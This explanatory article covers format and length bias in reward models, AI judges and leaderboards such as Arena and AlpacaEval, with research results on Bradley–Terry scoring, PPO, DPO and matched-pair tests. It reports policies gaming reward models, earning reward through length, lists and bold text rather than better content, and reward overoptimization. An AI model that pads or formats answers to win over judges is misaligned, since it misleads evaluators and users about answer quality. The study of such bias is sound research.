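# Format Bias in Reward Models and Format-Controlled Benchmarks

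## How preference votes become rewards and rankings

Format bias is a tendency to score an answer differently because of its layout, even when its content and usefulness are the same. Layout here means lists, bold text, headings and paragraphs. Language models produce it by writing Markdown, a plain-text markup that chat interfaces turn into formatted text. People can have this bias, and so can language models that compare answers and reward models, which give an answer a numerical score. Developers use the judgements of all three to train language models and to rank them on public leaderboards. Favouring bullet points can therefore change how models write and which model ranks first.

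Rewards and rankings both start from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label that records which answer a judge preferred, but not why. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

### One formula, two uses

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns wins and losses into scores. It gives each contestant a score r and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two scores:

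P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scored option about a 62% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a single score means little without another to compare it with.

When the contestants are answers, the formula trains a reward model. Developers typically copy a language model and replace its word-predicting output layer with one that returns a single number. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training then minimises

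loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the pairs, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve as above. If the preferred answer leads by 0.5, the loss is 0.47. If it trails by 0.5, the loss is 0.97, and training adjusts the model to close and then reverse that gap. Nothing in this expression refers to why the labeller chose as they did. If the preferred answers in a data set happen to be longer, or more often have bullet points, then higher scores for length or bullets will lower the loss, whatever the labellers actually valued.

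The same formula produces leaderboard scores when applied to whole language models. Arena, a public voting site, treats each vote as a match between two models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how each vote becomes a row of data with +1 for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. A logistic regression then finds the scores that best predict the outcomes, using the loss above with one score per model instead of one per answer. The site previously reported Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they switched because Bradley–Terry scores are better for statistical estimation. They also reweight the votes because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others. The scores reflect whatever won the votes, including both the correctness and the attractiveness of the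 answers.

### Training a policy against a reward

The language model being trained is called the policy. Developers have several ways to move it towards answers that earn a high reward. They normally limit how far it can drift from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. They usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy and the starting model give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

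Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method and does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact expression for the resulting drift from the starting model, log n − (n − 1)/n. The drift is about 1.8 units when choosing from 16 answers and about 5.9 when choosing from 1,000, so best-of-n stays close to the starting model even when it selects from many answers.

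Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does change the weights. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes a small update that renders high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats with fresh answers. What PPO maximises is the average of

r(x, y) − β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more probable than it was at the start loses about 0.23 points of reward.

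Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the fact that PPO's objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that relation for r gives β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

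loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In offline DPO, the pairs stay fixed. Iterative DPO, as described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), generates new answers with the current policy, gets them labelled, adds them to the data and trains again. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that the iterative version consistently beats the offline one but requires more generation and labelling. If the labeller is biased, offline DPO takes in that bias once, through a fixed set of labels, while iterative DPO and PPO send each new batch of answers back to the same labeller.

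Too much optimisation of any of these kinds can make a policy worse. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the small ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. In their PPO runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the large model's score at a given KL distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour a good deal while adding little KL. The penalty therefore limits how far a policy moves but does not control the direction.

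### Judges and benchmarks

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A pairwise judge like this sees both answers together, whereas a reward model scores each one separately (*JudgeBench*, 2024).

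AlpacaEval is a benchmark built on such a judge. As *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a model answers 805 fixed prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard last changed in December 2024, so its rankings are out of date, but much of the research on format bias uses AlpacaEval's prompts and results.

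On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). It opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. That same month, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users. Arena now adjusts its scores for length and formatting.

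*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models themselves. It contains prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with two answers, one of which people had verified as better, and it measures how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Guessing would earn 50%. Researchers use such tests because training a new language model with each reward model costs too much. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human-written prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

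### Length bias, the first well-studied case

Researchers first examined this kind of problem through length bias, the tendency to score an answer differently for being longer or shorter when its content and usefulness are the same. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then placed the rephrased copy before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. Acting as judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

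In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked response length through the whole training process. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and dated by present standards, on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes is counted as preferred. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one of them less helpful.

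| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

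Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward from training came from length. They sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared average rewards within each band. Better content should raise the reward within a band. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer bands, where rewards were already higher. That movement accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The share may be lower on Stack because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

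The WebGPT figure should be treated with some caution because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which leaves little to compare within a length band. In a second set of runs with a stronger drift penalty, the share of the gain that came at equal length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Length therefore still explained most of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD.

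Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model in PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as the ones trained on human or synthetic preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the AI judges used to compare answers may favour long ones, but this cannot fully explain the result. When they picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies. Training for length evidently changed something else as well. They guess that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions. Even so, the learned reward models contributed hardly anything that a token count did not.

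Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data had a fairly mild length imbalance, as always picking the longer answer matched the labels only 56% to 63% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation fell close to zero on WebGPT and Stack, but the reward models became less accurate. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62. These results don't prove that every extra token was worthless, since a longer answer can be more informative, as the researchers acknowledge.

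DPO has the same problem, even though it drops the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also over-optimise, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. Leaderboard scores are also easy to shift by changing length. Dubois and colleagues took AlpacaEval's own baseline model, which scores 50% against itself by construction, and changed only the instruction about length. Its score fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

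There were early signs that layout might matter as well. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that when only one of two answers contained a list, an early GPT-4 judge picked that answer 69% of the time and human annotators picked it 61% of the time. They picked the longer of two answers at almost the same rates, 68% and 64%. But answers with lists may also be longer or more thorough, and the padded lists in the test by Zheng and colleagues added both length and list items. These measurements therefore left open whether judges and reward models favor layout itself when length and content are equal. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) took up that question for lists, bold text and other format features.

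## When a preference for structured answers is a bias

A test for format bias keeps the prompt and the content of an answer fixed, changes only the layout, and compares the scores. A difference in score is not always bias, because layout often affects how useful an answer is. The bias is the part of the difference that goes beyond what readers gain or lose:

format bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the formatted version − share where that version serves readers better

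Suppose numbered steps serve readers better in 60% of cases, but a judge picks them in 90%. The judge overvalues numbering by 30 percentage points. If it picked them in fewer than 60% of cases, it would undervalue numbering.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a suitable pair. One answer names three benefits of exercise in an 11-word sentence, and the other lists the same benefits as three numbered items in 12 words. The answers differ only in layout and a trivial change of wording.

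Counting wins can exaggerate the bias of a reward model, because a reward model scores the same pair of answers the same way every time. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the list on every prompt. A reward model that has learned this exactly will score the list 0.41 higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a 60% chance of winning. But the list scores higher in every pair, so a simple count, which ignores the size of the gap, gives 100%.

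### Length, tone and position

Other features often change along with layout. One is tone, which includes exclamation marks, emojis and eager openings such as "Sure". Zhang and colleagues group these with lists and bold text as format biases, but a friendly opening changes an answer's wording, not its layout. Another is position, the order in which a judge sees the answers. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned towards the answer shown first, while human experts leaned towards the second. Showing each pair in both orders, as they did, balances this out.

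Length is harder to separate from layout. A list usually needs an introductory line and often a label for each item, and a long answer has more material to put into lists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses "chattiness" for long answers, heavy Markdown, emojis and bullet points, because training on preferences tends to increase them together. The book shows two answers to the same question from the Tülu 3 family of open models. The model trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs. The version that then went through DPO gave similar information in a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and bulleted sections, even though its training included a correction for length.

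### Three sources of the preference

A reward model may score lists higher because users want them, in which case no correction is needed. The annotators who labelled its training data may instead like lists more than users do, in which case the data needs different labels. Or training may have turned a mild pattern in the labels into a strong one, in which case the way the model is trained on them needs to change.

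Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for errors of the last sort. They took 100 short questions from Arena, had GPT-4o write answers, and had a language model rewrite them into pairs that differed mainly in structure. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference pairs, disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases. They disagreed in more than half of cases when the answers were full of jargon or vague claims. The models in the study preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, so if both figures cover the same models, people must have preferred it in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more.

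Some disagreement is unavoidable in such a comparison. If 60% of people prefer the list on every question, a majority of three people will still prefer the other answer about 35% of the time, however good the reward model is. A disagreement rate of 15% can therefore include few reward model errors, but chance alone cannot explain a rate above 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs on which the reward models had trained. When only one answer had a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% suggests that the reward models exaggerated this preference, but the comparison is imperfect because the answers in the training pairs differed in content as well as layout, and the second figure is a simple count of wins. Most of the preference for lists seems to come from people. Those people were judging answers to other people's questions,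 so we can't tell from the study whether they were expressing the taste of users or a habit of annotators.

### The case for treating format as quality

Critics of training on human preferences have dismissed it as "just style transfer". Lambert replies that style is closely tied to information and that people value it, since a new telling of a familiar story can become a bestseller. On this view, rewarding good layout means rewarding good writing. The claims that users vote for structured answers and that lists are easier to scan also support this view.

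The claim about votes is well supported. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven sets of preference pairs without choosing in advance which features to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. A small neural network then broke each difference down into a few recurring features, and a language model described those features in words. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when both answers had the same number of words.

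On Arena, using headings, lists and bold text was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. On Community Alignment, where annotators discuss questions of values with a language model, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Arena's answers come from many models, so heavy Markdown there may partly indicate a better model. That can't explain the Community Alignment result, because a single model wrote all the candidate answers. As Movva and colleagues point out, the results are still correlations, and an answer with bullet points may also be more concrete or better organised.

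There is much less evidence that lists help people read. One Community Alignment annotator chose a cycling itinerary because the list made the route easier to read and understand. That is plausible for a series of stops, but neither Movva and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues timed readers or tested their comprehension. Lists can also obscure an argument, because bullet points easily lose the words that connect one step to the next, such as "because" and "unless". Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that overusing lists leads to answers that fail to convey arguments better suited to prose.

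Lambert's main example of valuable style is the Llama 3 chat models, which did very well on Arena. Lambert attributes this to a more enjoyable personality, since they were more succinct and clever than other models of the time. This has little to do with lists. Lambert also thinks that many developers made their models too chatty, which is close to the opposite of succinct, and quotes a 2023 note from Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO had improved its models' results with human judges but worsened their benchmark results. Lambert shows that style can be part of quality, but this doesn't establish whether a particular list improves a particular answer.

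### The case against

Zhang and colleagues argue that even if some of users' preference for lists is genuine, training will push a policy towards layout, because the policy can earn reward through layout far more easily than through better content. They add that a small group of annotators usually represents the users developers want to satisfy. People may also vote quickly, and Lambert, who defends the value of style, accepts that longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to someone judging in a hurry.

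The point about effort is the strongest of these. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two correct answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous working until the researchers added bold text to the other. Adding bold text and a list also reversed its preference on a question about the last word ever spoken. Two selected examples cannot establish how often this happens, but they illustrate how little effort it can take to make up for a weaker explanation with formatting.

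The claim that annotators are not users is a weaker explanation for the preference for lists, because Arena's voters write their own prompts and also favour Markdown. These voters may still differ from people who use a chatbot for their work, since they compare two answers and may never use either.

Wu and Aji's experiment shows how much people can miss when they judge answers quickly. They chose 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 answer each in 12 ways. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained deliberate mistakes of fact or language. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. The researchers edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. They then had 377 crowd workers judge all 5,280 ordered pairs, with a 20-second wait before each choice could be submitted. Twenty experts with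 at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 pairs and took about two minutes over each. The table gives the Elo ratings for five of the 12 versions.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
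| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. The experts rated the short correct answers much higher. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with the experts when the errors were major, but both rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. GPT-4 sometimes rated the longer answer higher even when its written explanation mentioned major errors.

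Part of the preference for length may come from the instructions, which listed level of detail as a criterion, but they cannot explain everything. When Wu and Aji asked the crowd about accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963, so the workers seem to have missed the errors altogether. The experiment varied length and errors but not layout, so it does not show that lists hide errors. It does show that a crowd's votes can be a poor guide to how well an answer serves its readers, even on questions anyone could check.

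### Four difficult cases

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer begins with "Sure", adds an introductory sentence and numbers the countries. The rejected answer names five countries on one line. Both are correct, but the preferred answer has about three times as many words, and two of its countries are different. The researchers also use it to illustrate a preference for an affirmative tone. With so many differences, the example cannot show which feature caused the preference. A fair test would give the same five names, separated by commas in one version and line breaks in the other. Few readers would benefit much from one format over the other, so a strong preference between them would be a bias.

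Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, because the order matters and a cook who looks away from the screen has to find the right place again. A judge should therefore score them higher than the same instructions in a solid paragraph. The judge would be biased if it gave the same bonus to every numbered list, including a list of reasons for liking a film.

Bullet points make a condolence note worse, because a grieving reader may find them cold. A judge that scores the bulleted and plain versions equally is still biased toward bullets. If it picks the bulleted note half the time, but that version serves only 5% of readers better, it overvalues bullets by 45 percentage points. Human votes may not correct this bias. In Community Alignment, votes leaned against plain prose even when the user had asked for a drafted text, though annotators differed considerably.

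A preference for formatting is most clearly a bias when a classification task calls for a single word or phrase. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to assign a news headline to a category. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one was in bold. The answers had the same content, length and tone, and the bold didn't help the reader because there were no other words to distinguish the category from. If a program reads the answer, the asterisks may prevent it from recognising the category.

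### Different readers, different layouts

Movva and colleagues found that readers' preferences differ, which these cases do not account for. Many preferences reversed between data sets. For example, Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while annotators in PRISM, a collection of conversations about contentious topics, disliked it. The preference for structured answers over paragraphs was more consistent, appearing across the data sets. But within Community Alignment, where the researchers could follow individual annotators, people disagreed more about lists versus paragraphs than about any other feature.

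They measured this by giving each annotator a separate weight for paragraphs and estimating how widely the weights varied. The average was −0.37, so annotators generally preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42, about twice that of the next most divisive feature. From this they estimated that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The preference also varied with age, education and gender. Learning an individual's weight from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of that person's later choices, though only by about 1%.

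A reward model that gives every list the same bonus may match the average annotator perfectly and still be wrong for nearly one person in five. Solving this would require a reward that depends on who is asking, or at least on what the prompt asks for, and not just better labels from the same people.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt to the prompt in this way. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In a task about explaining armed robbery, for example, a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition suits a terse, formal answer, while one that asks for an explanation for a teenagers' workshop suits a longer, casual answer. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

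This design makes it easy to recognise a reward model with a fixed format preference. A model that always ranks the four answers in the same order will be right for exactly one of the four prompts (25%) and in exactly half of the paired comparisons (50%).

Across 24 reward-model set-ups, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored highest on paired comparisons, at 69.97%. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four answers at once, scored highest at picking the right answer out of four, at 49.27%. But the larger model was much less stable, giving the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller one. A Tülu 3 model trained with DPO, which Zhou and Li used as a reward model, scored 55% on paired comparisons, not far above what a fixed preference would score.

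Current reward models therefore adapt to what a prompt asks for, but unreliably. How far this applies to lists and bold text is uncertain. Only one of the five features concerns structure, and its range from "fragmented" to "rigorous" describes an answer's organisation more than its Markdown. Language models also wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the prompts make the desired style fairly clear. Many real requests, like the one for five countries, do not indicate a preferred layout, so a reward model has little to rely on except the average taste of its annotators.

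## Tests that change only the format of an answer

Researchers can measure how strongly judges respond to layout by counting how often lists and bold text appear in the answers that judges preferred, or by editing the layout of an answer and checking whether the judgement changes. Counting needs no new experiment, but it gives much weaker evidence.

### Formatting in winning and losing answers

In four collections of preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues measured seven features of the answers: length, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". The Arena collection contains visitors' votes on answers from more than 70 models. In the AlpacaEval collection, GPT-4 compared answers from 258 models with those of a GPT-4 baseline. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness,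 and the answer with the higher average counts as preferred. RLHFlow merges several open data sets, including UltraFeedback. The table gives the figure for preferred answers first, then the figure for rejected ones.

| Collection | Pairs | Labels from | Average words | With bold text | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | 700,000 | a mixture | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |
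| Arena | 49,865 | people | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |

Preferred answers had more bold text and more lists in all four collections. They were also 13% to 36% longer. Long answers have more room for lists, so judges who cared only about length could have produced the same pattern. Model quality is another confounder, because better models win more votes and may also use more Markdown.

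This problem is especially serious for AlpacaEval, where one answer in every pair comes from the same baseline model. If the baseline wins most of its comparisons, the figures for preferred answers mainly reflect how that model writes. Much of the increase in bold text from 16.8% to 42.8% could then come from the baseline's frequent use of bold.

The counts don't give a win rate for lists either, because that rate depends on how many pairs have a list in exactly one answer. On Arena, the share of answers with lists is about seven percentage points higher among preferred answers than among rejected ones. With that gap, the answer with the list won 62% of such pairs if they make up 30% of all pairs, and 57% if they make up half.

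Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually has stronger format preferences than people. The AlpacaEval figures for bold text fit this conclusion, but those for lists hardly do, because lists were about 1.2 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones on Arena, AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. The researchers also suggest that UltraFeedback shows weaker biases because GPT-4 had to rate qualities such as truthfulness separately. That may be true for other features, but the ratio for lists was no lower on UltraFeedback than on the other two datasets.

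Shin and Sala (2026) point out in *VoirDire* that when several AI judges agree, they may all have recognised the better answer, or they may all favour the same formatting. Collecting more verdicts would not show which, so Shin and Sala deliberately change surface features and record how each judge's scores move.

### Removing the formatting

A matched pair is two versions of one answer that differ only in the feature being tested. To make such pairs, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from Arena and generated answers with seven small open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. For each feature, they made 200 pairs by taking answers that contained it and removing it. Judges and reward models then evaluated both versions.

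The adjusted win rate is the share of comparisons that the formatted version won, counting each tie as half a win. A rate of 50% means no overall preference.

| Model | How it judges | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | language model trained to judge | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise-model | compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% |
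| ArmoRM | reward model that combines several ratings | 98% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after further training against other biases | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr | DPO policy used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50% |

If a judge had no preference, its scores on 200 pairs would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so 95% of them would fall within about seven points of 50%. Twelve of the 14 figures in the table lie outside that range. Eleven of them show a preference for formatting, and Zephyr's result for bold text shows a preference against it.

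The evidence on bold text is particularly clear because removing bold deletes only a few asterisks and leaves every word and line break in place. Length and content therefore cannot explain a win rate above 95% for the bold version. The win rate measures how consistently a model favours bold text, but not how strongly.

Lists are harder to remove. If a researcher deletes only the bullets or numbers, the short lines that remain don't read as prose, and a judge may prefer the original because the edit damaged it. Rewriting the items as a paragraph would avoid this, but it requires new connecting words and so changes more than the layout. Every pair also started from an answer that a model had already formatted. The results therefore show the effect of removing lists, often on prompts where a list was suitable. Adding lists to good prose might have a different effect.

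ArmoRM's 50.5% win rate for lists probably means that it preferred the list in about half the pairs and the plain version in the other half, since a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score. The win rate doesn't show whether ArmoRM was responding sensibly to what each prompt needed or to something irrelevant. ArmoRM rates several qualities of an answer before combining them, and Zhang and colleagues credit this design for its weaker format biases, but it still preferred bold 98% of the time.

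Training a reward model to reduce other biases can leave it with a format bias. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce several such biases, including length bias. After this training, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. A difference of more than about eight points between two such rates is unlikely to be due to chance, so the rise is probably real. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to training data that did not address format.

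Zephyr's results show that counting formats in the training data can be a poor way to predict what a model learns. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, where lists were more common in preferred answers, yet it showed no overall preference for them. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers (22.5%, against 24.0% in rejected ones), but Zephyr favoured them in 72% of matched pairs. These figures contradict Zhang and colleagues' description of Zephyr's preferences as consistent with its training data. Their scoring method may explain part of the mismatch. Zephyr is a policy without a separate reward model, so they used the change in each answer's log-probability during DPO as its reward.

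### Bold text against better working

Matched pairs show whether layout matters when content is equal. Zhang and colleagues also looked for cases in which layout outweighed a difference in content, including a question about the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. One answer explained the tangent function, listed the known quantities and divided 60 by 0.404 to get 148.51 metres. The other used the same method and got the same result, but named its variables and wrote its equations in formal notation.

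GPT-4 preferred the formal answer until Zhang and colleagues put section titles and key terms of the simpler one in bold, without changing its wording. The formal answer had only a small advantage, however. Both answers were correct, and the researchers' own reasons for rating the formal one higher include its equation formatting. A judge that rates two answers almost equally may also choose differently when asked again, so a single reversal is weak evidence. The two answers to the question about the last word ever spoken differed more. The simpler one offered imaginary scenarios, such as a scientist saying "Oops", while the other drew on religious, literary and philosophical sources. GPT-4 still preferred the simpler answer once it had bold text and a list.

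Some of the paper's other illustrations are not matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a preference for emojis with two short Twitter biographies for an architect called Jane. The preferred one has an emoji, but it also includes Jane's name, which the prompt supplied and the rejected one leaves out. In the example for links, the prompt asks for exact sentences from reliable sources. The preferred answer gives two sentences that it attributes to *The Guardian* and *Forbes*, while the rejected answer declines to quote anything. A judge with no preference for emojis or links might have made the same choices. These examples have the same weakness as the pairs behind the counts, in which two different models wrote the answers.

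### Comparing models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their matched pairs to people and used human preferences as a stand-in for the benefit to readers. Zhang and colleagues did not show theirs to people.

The researchers also controlled more carefully for the side effects of rewriting. A language model that restructures an answer tends to change the wording too, and a judge might react to that. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to make it more structured and then to reverse the change. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so GPT-4o had edited both versions.

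For the second rewrite in the structure test, the paper's appendix gives an instruction that belongs to the flattery test, which is to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers actually used that instruction, some of the supposedly plain versions may have kept their structure.

The reward models preferred the more structured version of an answer as often as people did, so their measured bias toward structure was about zero. By contrast, they preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%, a bias of about 26 percentage points. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people, a bias of about 27 points. The three AI judges in the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed most from people on length and vagueness rather than structure.

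The test may overstate how much people like structured answers, though. Participants were told to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which most people don't do when they read an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature becomes more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. In their test, structure correlated with human preference much more strongly than it did in the reward models' training data.

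People did not always agree, either. All three participants gave the same verdict on only about 42% of the 95 pairs with a clear majority. This estimate follows from the average agreement of 80.7%, which counts a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. The test used only 100 pairs, so it could also have missed a bias of a few percentage points.

### Searching for biases without a list

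Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes HUB-J, a method that instead examines cases where people and an AI judge disagreed to find features that might explain why. It then takes cases where they agreed, changes one feature of the input, and measures how the judge's decisions shift.

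EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a test that used 1,830 disagreements from five public data sets. Rewriting answers as "comprehensive lists" had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of judgements on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. The average was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. Any rewrite can change a judgement, but the low rates for jargon and narrative suggest that this explains only a small part of the effect of lists.

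The 39.4% figure is best read as the combined effect of the list format and whatever else the rewriting added. A *comprehensive* list may cover more ground than the original answer, and neither the abstract nor the news report establishes that the rewrites kept length and content constant. Length could matter a great deal, because the researchers found in separate tests that changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's judgement 36.6% of the time.

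*BiasScope* (2026) also found a formatting bias through automated search. Its judge, the small open model Qwen3-8B, preferred conventionally formatted text even when the content was functionally identical. The paper listed this preference separately from several preferences for longer answers. Researchers can therefore find format bias without setting out to look for it, although this kind of description does not show how large the bias is.

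### Giving the worse answer better formatting

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether formatting makes judges abandon correct choices. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including "beauty bias", a preference for attractive formatting even when the content is wrong.

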